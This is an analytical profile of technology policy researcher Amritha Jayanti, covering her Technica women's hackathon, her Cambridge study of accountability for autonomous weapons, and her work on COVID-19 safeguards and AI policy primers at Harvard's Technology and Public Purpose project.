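# Amritha Jayanti: career and work at the Belfer Center's Technology and Public Purpose project

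## Education and first posts, 2015 to 2019

Amritha Jayanti is a technology policy researcher who was associate director of the Technology and Public Purpose (TAPP) project at the Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs, a research center at Harvard Kennedy School. She is known for her work there, for a University of Cambridge study of responsibility for autonomous weapons (weapons that can select and attack targets without a person making each decision), and for *Starlink and the Russia-Ukraine War*, a 2023 Belfer Center essay about SpaceX's satellite internet service in Ukraine. Earlier, as an undergraduate at the University of Maryland, she founded Technica, a hackathon for women that students there still run every year. At a hackathon, small teams spend a day or two programming almost nonstop to build something from scratch, then show it to judges.

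The Belfer Center grew out of a program on science and arms control that the biochemist Paul Doty started at Harvard in the 1970s. Ash Carter, who founded TAPP, was a physicist who moved between Harvard and the Pentagon throughout his career. He ran the Defense Department's weapons buying from 2009, became deputy secretary in 2011, and was Barack Obama's last secretary of defense from 2015 to 2017. As deputy secretary he signed the department's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons, and as secretary he opened an office in Silicon Valley to bring commercial technology firms into defense work. He then returned to Harvard to direct the Belfer Center, and led TAPP until his death in 2022. In a Belfer Center press release about new fellows, he described the project's mission as steering how people build and run new technology so that it serves "the overall public good." TAPP's term for that good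 is "public purpose," which technology should serve alongside private profit.

### Bitcamp and Technica

Jayanti entered the University of Maryland in the fall of 2014 to study computing. She recalled in *Inside the Feminist Tech Jamboree Helping Girls Break Barriers in STEM*, a 2019 Ms. magazine article, that five of the 100 students in one class were women and that she found it harder to take part in discussion. The imbalance in that class was greater than in the field nationally. According to Maryland Today's *Coding Opportunity*, men were earning a little over four times as many undergraduate computer science degrees as women, and thousands fewer women earned one in 2013 than in 1985.

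In April 2015 she went to her first hackathon, Bitcamp, a 36-hour event on the Maryland campus. Nearly 1,100 people took part, the great majority of them men. Maryland Today reported that the imbalance did not bother Jayanti while she and her team were working, but that it bothered her female friends. She described men who "talk like they know everything about the field" and drop the names of people and companies, until "asking questions makes you feel like a burden." She did not think they meant any harm.

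In November 2016, the Dingman Center, the entrepreneurship center at Maryland's business school, published *An Interview with Amritha Jayanti, the Founder of Technica*. In it, she traced the idea for Technica to her first-year classes in computer science and engineering, where imposter syndrome had made her less willing to ask questions and explore. She was sure that others felt the same, and she wanted a place where they could ask questions "without the fear of looking 'clueless'."

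The two accounts differ slightly, but both can be true, because a student can be at ease in a team of friends at a hackathon and silent in a lecture hall. Beginners learn computing by asking basic questions, and both accounts describe how a room full of confident men makes those questions more embarrassing to ask. As a result, some women ask fewer questions, learn less, and conclude that the field is not for them.

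Through Technica, a women-only hackathon, Jayanti tried to make asking questions easy again. She told Maryland Today that women would try a hackathon in a place that felt safer, learn what one was, and discover that they already had the skills to compete. "And then later they'll be comfortable in the coed environment," she said.

Jayanti organized the first event with a team of 15 students, according to Dayak's *Technica 2020 Empowers Women Virtually* (2020). It took place on November 7 and 8, 2015. Steininger reported in the student article *Technica* that about 1,000 women registered, and the news service CNS Maryland (2015) reported that nearly 400 came to the university's Ritchie Coliseum. Some teams built video games, and one made hardware that produced a pulsing light show in response to music. Other women didn't build a project. A bioengineering sophomore who arrived knowing "like,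 zero about computers" spent much of the time in workshops and on practice exercises in the programming language Python.

The early part of the argument holds up well, since Technica did reach people whom ordinary hackathons were missing. In slides from 2016, its organizers reported that the event was the first hackathon for 85% of the women who attended, and that 19% were still in high school or middle school. They put the share of women at mixed hackathons at only 18%.

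There is much less evidence that these women then moved on to mixed events. The one good example is Gesna Aggarwal, who first came to Technica as a freshman in 2017 and went on to compete and win at male-dominated hackathons, according to Maryland Today's *Technica Broadens Its Horizons* (2020). She was an unusually committed participant, since she later ran Technica. Neither the organizers' slides nor the university's articles include a count of how many attendees later entered a mixed hackathon, which would be a fair test.

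The argument also has a weakness, because a safer first event changes the newcomer but not Bitcamp. When the Dingman Center asked why women hesitate to enter technology, Jayanti gave two explanations. One was that women are "inherently more realistic" about their chances of success, for which she cited a study she did not name. The other was that women who see few people like themselves turn away from cultures that do not welcome them. If culture is the main problem, the confidence women gain at Technica will be of limited help.

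Jayanti's partial answer was to bring men into the conversation. She said men who supported Technica often brought along friends who were doubtful until someone talked it through with them. Men could also volunteer or mentor at the event, according to Technical.ly's *UMD College Park’s Technica is angling to be the biggest female hackathon*.

Jayanti and her team changed Technica's format for its second year. She told the Dingman Center that many women had wanted to start building immediately, and that the introductory workshops took up part of their weekend. The team therefore added "Tech + X", a week of workshops and panels before the event, where people could learn basic skills. The week also showed how technology was changing other industries, to attract students from outside computer science. One panel covered technology and social entrepreneurship. Technical.ly noted that Tech + X was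 open to all genders, which brought to Technica some of the mixed-gender company that Jayanti wanted women to grow comfortable in.

The 2016 event moved to a larger hall, and the organizers provided six free bus routes, including one with a stop in Ontario. They needed 600 participants to pass Pearl Hacks, a women's hackathon in North Carolina that held the national record. More than 825 came, making it the largest all-women hackathon in the world, according to the University of Maryland's *Technica Becomes Largest All-Women Hackathon* (2016). More than 275 were under 18, and half of the students were majoring outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

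Technica continued without its founder. About 900 people took part in 2019, and nearly 2,700 signed up in 2020, when the pandemic forced the event online. Maryland Today called that roughly triple the normal attendance, but this compares registrations with attendance, and in the first year fewer than half of those who registered came. The tenth event, in October 2024, had more than 1,700 registered competitors, a record for attendance according to Maryland Today's *A ‘Nerd Sleepover’—and Much More*. The 2025 event drew more than 400 people in person and 100 online, according to the University of Maryland's *Technica Marks Another Year of Innovation in Tech* (2025). The university's *Technica* page describes it as a registered nonprofit for "underrepresented genders" in computing, with tracks for research and for startups.

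In 2015 Jayanti had talked about what women stood to gain from computing. By 2019 she was making another case for the event, that everyone else stood to gain from having women in the field. "Women in technology is not diversity for diversity's sake," she told Ms., because a wider range of human experience changes how people research and develop technology. This argument is much closer to the concerns of her later policy work.

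### Startup Shell and San Francisco

When asked about role models in 2016, Jayanti said she had mentors instead and named two Maryland graduates, Mackenzie Burnett and Jeff Hilnbrand. Burnett clearly influenced her. According to Burnett's University of Maryland profile, she had founded the hackathon Bitcamp, directed a student business incubator called Startup Shell, and graduated through a program in which students design their own majors. Jayanti got the idea for Technica at Bitcamp, and later directed Startup Shell and graduated through the same program.

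Startup Shell gives student founders a shared workspace and helps them start companies. Students set it up in a storage closet in 2012, according to the University of Maryland's *Startup Shell* page. It soon had 83 members, and the student directors were paying for the space themselves, according to *UMD Startup Shell Kicks Off Launch Campaign for Innovation Fund*, the university's appeal for $10,000 to support student companies.

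By the fall of 2016, Jayanti was executive director and was also helping to organize the second Technica. That October she led Startup Shell's side of a two-day festival with the Dingman Center. The festival was for students who were interested in entrepreneurship but had not yet founded anything, according to the Dingman Center's *spark* (2016). Dean Chang, a university administrator who later became Jayanti's faculty mentor, opened it with an exercise in design thinking, a way of developing products based on users' needs. Much like Technica, the festival was an easy first event for people who were curious but had not found a way in.

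In 2017 she took a year off from her degree and became the first product manager at an early-stage startup in San Francisco. Her profiles from Maryland and Cambridge don't name the company or describe its product. She also interned on J.P. Morgan's data research and development team.

### Degree and Brookings

Sources disagree about what Jayanti studied. The University of Maryland (2015) called her a computer engineering major when it announced the first Technica. A press advisory from the University of Maryland (2016) called her a computer science major, as did the Dingman Center the same month. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, where she was a visiting summer researcher, listed a degree in science and technology policy. Her profile on the aggregator me.sh, *Amritha Jayanti*, lists computer engineering, public policy and economics.

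The University of Maryland's *2019 Individual Studies Graduates* shows that she graduated with a B.S. in Science and Technology Policy. She designed the major herself through the Individual Studies Program, whose students combine classes from across the campus (Shih, *When No Major on Campus Is the Right Fit*, 2025). It drew on computer science, public policy and economics, which probably explains most of the aggregator's list. The earlier labels were probably right when people wrote them, and she changed majors after November 2016. Her year in San Francisco would explain why she graduated in 2019 rather than with the class of 2018.

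Her final project examined Dragonfly, a censored search engine that Google was developing for the Chinese market. According to the University of Maryland, she studied the technical workings of Google's search product, analyzed the economic incentives, and assessed how well policies and governance worked. The university's summary does not give her conclusions. In Dragonfly, a company's commercial interest conflicted with the public's interest in open information, and she returned to that kind of conflict in her essay on Starlink.

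By then she had laboratory experience in biomedical optics, data visualization and human-computer interaction, and cybersecurity. She was also a fellow in a university program on science diplomacy.

Her first policy post was at the Center for Technology Innovation, part of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. The University of Maryland lists the job as an internship, while CSER called her a "policy researcher." Both may well describe the same work, since interns at think tanks often do research, but "intern" is more specific and safer to use.

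Neither profile gives dates. The Brookings commentary *It's time to start thinking about governance of autonomous weapons* credits Jayanti as a contributor and includes a photograph from March 21, 2019. This is the best evidence of when she was at Brookings, and it suggests she was there around the end of her degree, shortly before she took up the same subject at Cambridge.

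## The Cambridge study of responsibility for autonomous weapons

Jayanti's first published work on autonomous weapons was the 2019 Brookings commentary, which she co-wrote. The Pentagon had opened a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center the year before, and China and Russia were also investing heavily in AI. The commentary argued that a total ban on autonomous weapons would be hard to enforce, and that governments would struggle to take AI back out of their defense strategies. It proposed regulation in five areas instead. Defense agencies should measure how systems perform in tests, so that others can oversee them before deployment. A person should be able to step in when a system fails. Staff should keep their technical knowledge up to date, governments should control who receives data, algorithms and hardware when they trade weapons, and cybersecurity should be a priority.

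The authors did not explain why a ban would be hard to enforce. The usual reason is that an autonomous drone can be identical to a remotely piloted one except for its software. This is also a problem for their second proposal, since an inspector would have as much trouble confirming that a person can intervene. The five areas also don't address who should be held responsible when a weapon kills the wrong person, which became Jayanti's subject at Cambridge.

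Jayanti spent a summer at CSER, a Cambridge center that studies threats to humanity's survival. Her CSER profile doesn't give the year, but it was most likely 2019, because the profile includes her Maryland degree, which she finished in 2019, and she started at TAPP that year. The work led to *It Takes a Village* (2020), a short paper she wrote with Shahar Avin, a senior research associate at the center. They presented it at a workshop that year, CSER posted it in November, and a 2024 anthology on global risk reprinted it.

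### The British position and the mock inquiry

Jayanti and Avin set out to test the British government's claim that it needed no new rules for autonomous weapons. British diplomats had made their case in 2018 to a group of government experts in Geneva. The group meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects. *It Takes a Village* (Jayanti and Avin, 2024) summarizes the British view that a full ban could be counterproductive and that Britain already had a robust system for checking new weapons. That system includes the Article 36 review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances.

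Britain also wanted the talks to concentrate on human control, because it feared that countries would never agree on definitions. The common phrase in these debates is "meaningful human control," the idea that people must keep real control over a weapon's use of force. Most people who use the phrase are thinking of the moment of targeting. They consider an operator to have meaningful control if she understands what the weapon is about to attack and has time to stop it.

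The researchers tested whether existing governance was enough by asking who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon failed. They adapted a war-game scenario that the think tank RAND had published in 1998, so that a British autonomous weapon kills a civilian during an extraction mission in Egypt. They role-played the scenario with a group of experts based in Cambridge and revised it based on what they learned.

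The researchers then ran a mock parliamentary inquiry by interviewing 18 experts in fields including British military strategy, procurement, weapons development, humanitarian law, military ethics and robotics. Each interview lasted 45 to 120 minutes. They asked the experts who was responsible, what those people would have to explain and justify, what an inquiry would need to know before it could decide, and whether the weapon's autonomy left any gaps.

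An inquiry suits this question because it works backward from a death to the decisions behind it. People can easily agree in general terms that human control is important without going further, but when they have to explain a civilian's death, they must name the decisions that mattered.

### Eight stages of human decision

Jayanti and Avin concluded that accountability "is in the details." They wrote that meaningful human control had become an "idée fixe" that led officials and experts to think about the final targeting decision and neglect everything before it. The interviews pointed to eight stages at which people make decisions that affect whether a weapon is safe and lawful.

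| Stage | Examples of decisions | Who makes them |
|---|---|---|
| Military need | Whether the need is real, and which technology to pursue | Ministry of Defence, its procurement agency, contractors |
| Technical design | Whether to build for general use or one task; how to document known failures | Contractors, defense scientists |
| Human-computer interaction | What data to show the operator, and what to log for investigators | Contractors, defense scientists, operators |
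| Testing | Which adversaries and surprises to simulate; how to test person and machine together | Contractors, procurement agency, operators |
| Procurement | Article 36 review; cost against performance; how much training to buy | Procurement agency, Article 36 reviewers, contractors |
| Deployment | What to tell commanders about the weapon's limits; how civilians may react to it | Commanders, operators |
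| Engagement | How to keep operators alert; how to hand over control during an operation | Operators |
| Performance feedback | How to report faults and correct them | Operators, commanders, procurement agency, contractors |

The Egypt case makes the table more concrete. Suppose, for illustration, that the weapon is guarding a landing zone and fires on a van whose driver is heading home. Investigators who considered only the final decision would question the operator, who could have stopped the attack but did not. She would reply that her screen labeled the van hostile and that she had six seconds to act.

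Other people had settled both long before. The contractor's designers chose to show a single label because a display full of probabilities had confused operators in trials. Jayanti and Avin list this trade-off between clarity and completeness under human-computer interaction. The contractor's engineers knew that the system often misjudged civilian vans at dusk, and recorded this deep in a manual. The testers simulated enemy vehicles but no frightened drivers.

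Then the procurement agency bought less training so it could afford more weapons. The Article 36 reviewers approved the weapon on the assumption that troops would use it in open country, but the commander, who didn't know this, sent it to the edge of a town. The operator had taken over from a colleague four minutes before the van appeared. A sergeant had reported the same error after an exercise the previous year, but nobody passed his report to the contractor.

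Nobody in this version behaves outrageously, yet people could have prevented the death at almost every stage. Replacing the operator would fix very little. Much of this would also be true of a guided missile with a bad display. But with an autonomous weapon, designers and testers decide more of what counts as a target, so they bear more of the responsibility.

It is less clear how far any of this contradicts the British government. In 2018 British diplomats had themselves called for a "through-life" approach, with human control at various stages and not just in the final attack, and the eight stages largely agree with that. Unless people are handling some of the stages badly, the list is not evidence against the claim that existing governance is sufficient, and Jayanti and Avin do not say which stages those would be. In its 2020 abstract, CSER promised "key gaps" that every military should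 address. The summary in the 2024 reprint refers instead to "intervention points." An intervention point is a place where somebody could act, and it is a gap only if nobody does.

### The three recommendations

Jayanti and Avin's first recommendation was that governments and experts discuss the whole chain of control and the responsibility that people along it share. This would take almost no effort, and it would change which questions investigators ask in an inquiry.

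They also wanted everyone who works on these weapons to be trained in humanitarian law, robot ethics and schemes of responsibility. An engineer who knew the law of targeting might see that the problem with vans should be listed on the commander's briefing sheet. They hoped training would protect standards from geopolitical pressure and financial incentives, but added that it would work only alongside reporting and transparent procedures.

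Training offers much less protection when the pressure comes from senior leaders. In January 2026 the US Defense Department issued a memo on AI. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), the memo apparently removed a requirement that operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment." Well-trained engineers and officers could object to such a change but could not reverse it.

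The last recommendation was to recognize that some technical decisions are political. Jayanti and Avin wrote that how a system chooses its actions, and what it shows people, is "a highly political decision," especially in war. They wanted militaries to work out which design choices are political, who should take part in them, and how to account for them afterward. In the Egypt case, somebody had to decide how sure the system must be before labeling a van hostile. A low threshold protects British troops but puts Egyptian drivers at risk. A minister can defend that choice in Parliament, but an engineer who sets the threshold alone may not notice that it is a choice. Jayanti and Avin give this recommendation, the most original of the three, only a paragraph.

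### Whether anyone is left to answer

When several groups share responsibility, each can blame the others. The contractor wrote the warning down, the reviewers approved a different use, and the commander did not know. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands.

Jayanti and Avin have a partial reply. Several items on their list would leave evidence for an inquiry, including logs for legal investigation, records of known failures, and documents that explain each trade-off. They also refer to a "comprehensive collective responsibility scheme," but do not design one. Their proposals would help an inquiry find out what each person did, but not decide who must resign, pay or stand trial.

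The philosopher Seumas Miller goes further in *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)* (2025). He treats collective responsibility as joint responsibility, which each member of a group bears for what they do together. He gives the example of a drone strike on a man laying a bomb. The soldier who spots the man, the analysts who study the video, the commander who gives the order and the operator who fires all share responsibility for the killing. Each is also responsible for their own part, so sharing responsibility does not relieve anyone of it.

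Miller also denies that an unpredictable weapon creates a gap in moral responsibility. Commanders and politicians who deploy a weapon that they knew, or should have known, might behave unpredictably are responsible for the harm it does. Designers and manufacturers who had the same information share that responsibility. In the Egypt case, the commander's best defense is that he did not know, but that defense fails if it was his job to find out, because then he should have known.

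Miller points out that institutions can assign duties to particular roles in advance, for example through standard operating procedures, and then hold people liable, individually and jointly, when they fail to carry them out. The Ministry of Defence could require a named officer to sign a statement of the weapon's known limits before each deployment. Such a rule would supply much of what *It Takes a Village* lacks.

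Legal responsibility is harder to assign, and Miller allows that there may be a legal gap even where there is no moral one. In *Accountability for Autonomous Lethality*, Dan Kuwali, a Malawian brigadier general and legal scholar, describes a "chain of responsibility" that resembles the eight stages but adds legal liability. Manufacturers would answer for defects and inadequate safeguards, programmers for algorithms that foreseeably break the law, and commanders for using a weapon without proper human control. The state would answer if it failed to review or supervise.

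But Kuwali also warns that criminal law usually requires intent, knowledge, recklessness or negligence, which prosecutors may struggle to prove when a system is opaque. Human Rights Watch expects the same difficulty with operators and developers. Marta Bo, a legal scholar, disputes that mistakes in war, whether or not AI caused them, will always leave gaps in accountability. In the Egypt case, a criminal court might well convict nobody, but it would be an exaggeration to say that nobody would be answerable, because the army could still discipline the commander and Britain could still owe compensation.

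A government could also use the eight stages as an excuse to deploy a weapon that nobody can call off, by saying that hundreds of people controlled it over ten years. Kuwali reports that supporters of autonomous weapons already argue that human decisions in design, programming and deployment can provide a basis for responsibility. Jayanti and Avin do not endorse this excuse, and they call control over targeting "an important component." But they never say whether good decisions early on can make up for having no control at the end.

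Miller argues that they cannot. In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025), he calls for prohibiting weapons that leave humans out of the loop, while accepting some that a person supervises and can override. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots took a similar position in its *Statement on Box V* (2026), telling the UN expert group that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control, and that users' understanding of how a system works is a key component of that control. Designers and trainers provide most of that understanding, which suggests that decisions in the earlier of the eight stages matter largely because they determine whether the person at the end has any real control.

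### What 18 interviews can show

Interviews like these are a reasonable way to find decisions overlooked in a debate. If a procurement specialist says that training budgets affect how operators use a weapon, that is worth recording even if nobody else says it. The interviews cannot show how often each stage goes wrong or which stage is the most dangerous.

The paper also makes its evidence hard to weigh. It does not quote the experts or give the number who raised each point. According to CSER's abstract, the experts' ideas of future weapons and of accountability sometimes contradicted one another, but the paper does not describe these disagreements. Jayanti and Avin also did not report running the same case with an ordinary weapon. If experts had traced a death from a conventional missile through the same eight stages, we would learn about military accountability in general from those stages,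 but little about autonomy.

Jayanti and Avin called their findings preliminary and said that a full report was in preparation. The September 2024 reprint still includes that statement, but the full report, which might have settled some of the open questions, does not appear to have been published.

### The Lords inquiry and the Geneva talks

The House of Lords later held a real inquiry, though into policy and not a death. Its committee on AI in weapon systems, set up in January 2023, published *Proceed with Caution* that December, with 36 conclusions and recommendations. The committee's members came from the heart of Britain's political and security establishment, according to Drone Wars' *Proceed in Harmony* (2024). They concluded that the government must ensure human control "at all stages of a system's lifecycle, from design to deployment." Jayanti and Avin had written something very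 close to this three years earlier, which makes their main conclusion look sound, if not especially radical.

Unlike *It Takes a Village*, the committee also asked for an operational definition of autonomous weapons. Jayanti and Avin did not need one because the eight stages apply to any weapon, but a government that wanted to require special training or reviews would have to say which weapons the rules covered.

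The government changed little in response. Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting responsibly on military AI* reported its reply that it had already committed to meaningful human control. In a Lords debate in April 2024, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024), a speaker complained that ministers still resisted a definition and still considered existing humanitarian law sufficient. The speaker said that without a definition, Britain could keep asserting that it had no fully autonomous weapons.

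Diplomacy advanced slowly. In December 2021 the members of the conventional weapons treaty could not agree to begin negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Military Powers Stymie Ban* (2021). The expert group kept working on a draft, which by November 2024 included duties for states across a weapon's "entire life cycle" and a duty to ensure human accountability, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), also refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control." The draft thus combines the wide view of responsibility that Jayanti and Avin wanted with control over the use of force, which they thought had received too much attention. In September 2026, Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128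 countries had agreed on a text defining the weapons. Britain had once doubted that countries could agree on a definition.

On November 21, 2026, the treaty's members agreed to begin drafting an instrument to regulate autonomous weapons. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that nearly 100 countries had wanted a mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban, but the United States and others opposed it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules.

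The decision goes against Britain's earlier claim that no new agreements were needed. Britain belongs to the treaty, whose members decide by consensus, so it at least did not block the drafting. But the instrument may be nonbinding, and if it only restates existing humanitarian law, the British position that Jayanti and Avin tested will hardly change.

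## Work at TAPP under Ash Carter, 2019 to 2022

After Cambridge, Jayanti joined TAPP in 2019 to work under Ash Carter, who had signed the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons. Her first job title and the month she started are unclear. The earliest dated publication that credits her alone as editor is a factsheet on artificial intelligence from January 2020. The Belfer Center (2021) listed her as associate director in its 2021 annual report, so she was promoted no later than that year.

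The same list has Carter as faculty director and Laura Manley as director "until August 2021." It includes no successor, and the Belfer Center does not seem to have announced one. Jayanti therefore held the most senior title on the list after Carter's for the rest of the year. She may well have run the project day to day, but the annual report has no information about who took over Manley's work.

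### Staff and programs

Carter set up TAPP in 2018, and it stayed small. Besides Carter, Manley and Jayanti, the 2021 list has a project manager, two research assistants and Carter's executive assistant. Much of their work was bringing other people together.

The project started a resident fellowship in 2020 for people from government, business and nonprofits. The first seven fellows included a physicist from the White House science office and a genomics researcher, according to the Belfer Center's *A Year Like No Other*. That group finished in May 2021, and the next six fellows worked on problems such as the digital divide and the governance of smart cities.

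TAPP also had non-resident fellows, who shared their expertise while working elsewhere. One in the 2021-22 class was Karen Hao, a journalist who in March 2021 had published a nine-month investigation of Facebook's work on responsible AI. Another in that class was Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had led the technical side of that work until September, according to the Belfer Center's *Harvard Kennedy School’s Technology and Public Purpose Project 21-22 Class*.

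The Boston Tech Hub was a monthly discussion group for professors, executives and officials. Carter and Frank Doyle, then dean of Harvard's engineering school, described how it worked in *Boston Tech Hub Faculty Working Group Annual Report 2019-2020* (2020). The group examined particular technologies each fall and considered policies for them each spring. Its eight sessions in 2021 covered subjects including social media recommendation algorithms, offshore energy and organs-on-a-chip.

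The Tech Spotlight was an award for technology projects that showed a commitment to public purpose, and a casebook described the winners. Sources date it to both 2019 and 2020, probably because TAPP launched it in 2019 and held the first ceremony in October 2020.

In August 2021, TAPP and Harvard's Shorenstein Center, which studies media and politics, launched the Democracy and Internet Governance Initiative (DIGI). Carter chaired it with Nancy Gibbs, the Shorenstein Center's director. They planned to compare government regulation of digital platforms with self-governance by the companies, under three headings: the right to speak, the right to truth and the right to safety.

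Jayanti's name appears on few of these programs. The Belfer Center's casebook (2021) lists Ariel Higuchi as project lead and Jayanti as part of the "core team." In the Belfer Center's annual report for the previous year (2020), Carter credited Manley with leading TAPP, and Manley and Mike Miesen with a report on how Congress gets scientific advice. He credited Jayanti with a paper on COVID-19 and with helping to start monthly staff discussions on diversity, which covered recruitment, hiring and mentoring. As an associate director, she presumably contributed to much more, but her written work is easiest to assess.

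### The COVID-19 paper

Colin O'Leary, Jayanti and Michael Mina argued in the Belfer Center's *Considering Public Purpose in the Time of COVID-19* (2020) that governments should not drop safeguards because of a crisis. They wrote it that April, when the virus had killed about 210,000 people. They warned that the long-term harm from undertested products could outweigh the relief they brought. They wanted developers and officials to ask whether each test, drug or vaccine worked, whether companies could make enough of it, who would get it, whether it was ethical to try it on people yet, and how to explain the uncertainty to the public.

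Their analysis was strongest on hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that President Trump had promoted. A French study had found that it worked, but the researchers had excluded one patient who died and three who went into intensive care because they could not collect samples from them, so none of the four counted as a treatment failure. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorized the drug for emergency use anyway, and withdrew the authorization that June.

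Their evidence on testing shows harm from both too much control and too little. Early on, emergency rules had largely restricted American laboratories to a single government test, which left the country short of tests. The FDA then loosened its rules so far that poor tests flooded the market. They still called the loosening "arguably a necessary one," but offered no way to judge how much delay a safeguard is worth, a hard question for officials that spring.

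They also worried that Moderna had given a volunteer its vaccine 63 days after scientists published the virus's genome, while preclinical testing was still under way. By January 2021, Carter was writing about the distribution of "safe and effective vaccines." This suggests that running two steps at once is much less dangerous than skipping one, though the paper treats the two as nearly the same. It doesn't refute the paper, because the manufacturers still ran large randomized trials, the safeguard its authors valued most.

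### The 2020 factsheet on artificial intelligence

TAPP's factsheets were short briefings for lawmakers and their staff. In 2021 TAPP published three, on batteries, vaccine platforms and differential privacy (which protects people in a data set by mixing in false data). It was also researching satellite constellations, the subject of Jayanti's later essay on Starlink. The series, which TAPP later renamed "primers," also included one on post-quantum cryptography (encryption that should withstand attack by a quantum computer).

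Jayanti edited *Artificial Intelligence* (Santus, Christin and Jayaram, 2020), a factsheet that defines AI as machines performing tasks that typically require human intelligence. It attributes AI's recent growth to more data, faster hardware and better algorithms. It then explains the main approaches: symbolic AI, in which people write down knowledge as rules, and machine learning, in which a system builds its own model from data. The system may learn from examples that people have labeled, look for similarities in unlabeled data, or try actions and receive rewards. This explanation is enough for a congressional aide to understand why biased data tends to produce a biased system.

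They listed risks including opaque decisions, discrimination, loss of privacy, job losses, convincing fake videos and companies hoarding data. They noted that an attacker might make a self-driving car read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. They wrote that the United States mostly applied older laws, such as product liability, to AI. They thought a single regulator would struggle with so broad a field, and that the right rules might depend on the application.

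The most useful part is an appendix of questions for lawmakers to ask about an AI system. They include whether the AI is "foreseeably capable of taking human life," whether a person can override it, and what the operator knows about the situation when deciding whether to do so. Lawmakers can also ask whether training is required and what the alternatives to automating the task were.

Several of these questions closely match the stages of decision in *It Takes a Village*, which Jayanti was working on around the same time. She may have written or asked for them, though the factsheet does not credit the appendix to anyone. They have the same limitation as the Cambridge paper, since they give a lawmaker things to ask but no way to judge the answers. An aide who learns that a system is right 97% of the time still has to work out whether that is good enough.

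### The 2023 primer

*Artificial Intelligence & Machine Learning* (Abail, Nadadur and colleagues, 2023) updated the factsheet in April 2023 and merged it with one on machine learning from June 2019. Jayanti was one of the primer's five authors, and Higuchi led the series. The primer also lists Jayanti and Bogdan Belei as the editors of the two original factsheets. Belei probably edited the 2019 one, since Jayanti had only just graduated.

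ChatGPT had come out five months earlier, and the authors added an explanation of generative AI. They asked whether developers may train models on copyrighted work without permission, and who owns or is responsible for what the models produce. They also covered the carbon emissions from training and the poor working conditions of some people who label data. They added the concern that police might not tell suspects that facial recognition had identified them, which would leave the suspects unable to contest the identification.

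The section on law was much longer. The authors reported that the number of proposed state and federal bills with AI provisions rose from two in 2012 to 131 in 2021. Only 2% of the federal bills became law, compared with 20% of the state bills. The authors also took a firmer position than the one in the factsheet, writing that the United States needed a comprehensive AI strategy if it wanted to lead on international rules.

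The newer version no longer includes the appendix of questions or the entry on the Pentagon's weapons directive, which had been reissued only three months before. A staffer preparing for a hearing would probably find the older version more useful.

The updating was also uneven. The updated version corrected a mistake about which version of AlphaGo had beaten the world champion at Go, but it described a federal framework for managing AI risk as already released in one place and as still to come in another. It also wrongly gave DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, as an example of adversarial learning, in which two models improve by competing.

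Much of both versions is now out of date. Each described AI applications as narrow, with every system designed for one task, and the 2023 version added that artificial general intelligence was "still not foreseeable in the near future." By late 2026 a single model could write large programs, prove new mathematical theorems and work for hours as an agent, so the claim about narrowness is now wrong, however "general" is defined. Both versions also described reinforcement learning, a reward-based training method, as disappointing on open-ended problems. AI companies now use it to train agents to work on such problems.

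This also weakens the advice about regulation. Leaving cars to one agency and medical diagnosis to another makes sense when each AI system does one job, but a general model does both and belongs to neither agency. The question of how to align AI with human values, however, is still relevant, though both versions left it until the end, under "long-term concerns."

### Carter on engineers and government

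Carter thought engineers and officials shared responsibility for what technology does to people. Carter (2022) argued in *The Moral Dimension of AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that America industrialized successfully because government supplied what inventors and investors did not. Public schools prepared farm workers for factory jobs, and safety standards let people trust factory-made food. He expected the same of AI, writing that "AI and ethics will mix best when tech and government mix well."

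Carter wanted companies to make ethics a design requirement, audit their data for bias, and have several qualified people check sensitive work. His model was the handling of nuclear weapons, which always takes two people. Even as secretary of defense, he was not allowed to be alone with one. He also wanted government to fund research on ethical design, make it a condition of purchase, and help certify that systems meet industry-wide standards. His best practical argument for involving government is that companies will not show rivals how their systems work, but regulators routinely handle trade secrets and so can check those systems.

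Carter's example of failed checking is the Boeing 737 Max, which crashed twice after regulators apparently missed the significance of changes to its flight controls. But regulators were already working closely with Boeing, whose own employees did much of the certification work. Carter doesn't explain how officials can rely on an industry's expertise and still stand up to it. TAPP's published principles don't explain this either. They call for "strong and trusted linkages between the tech sector and government," although trust was part of the problem at Boeing.

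### Carter's account of the weapons directive

Carter wrote that when he conceived the 2012 directive, he imagined facing reporters the morning after an airstrike had killed bystanders and telling them, "It's tragic, but it's not our fault: the machine did it." He thought people would rightly find that answer immoral. Jayanti and Avin built their mock inquiry around a very similar scene.

But he described the policy as stricter than it was. In the essay he recalled telling people that the Pentagon would not use "truly autonomous systems" to apply lethal force. In the GZERO Media clip *Ash Carter Explains How the U.S. Military Uses Autonomous Weapons*, he went further, saying that as the directive reads, "there will not be weapons that are autonomous" and a human being will always be involved in the decision.

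The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," a phrase that can be interpreted broadly. It allows some autonomous weapons to go through the ordinary approval process. These include human-supervised weapons that select and attack targets other than people to defend a base or a crewed vessel from a sudden attack, and autonomous systems that use nonlethal means, such as electronic jamming, against equipment.

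Other autonomous weapons, including any designed to kill people, need approval from two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before development and again before fielding. In urgent cases, those officials can ask the deputy secretary to waive every approval requirement except the legal review. Carter was deputy secretary when the directive took effect.

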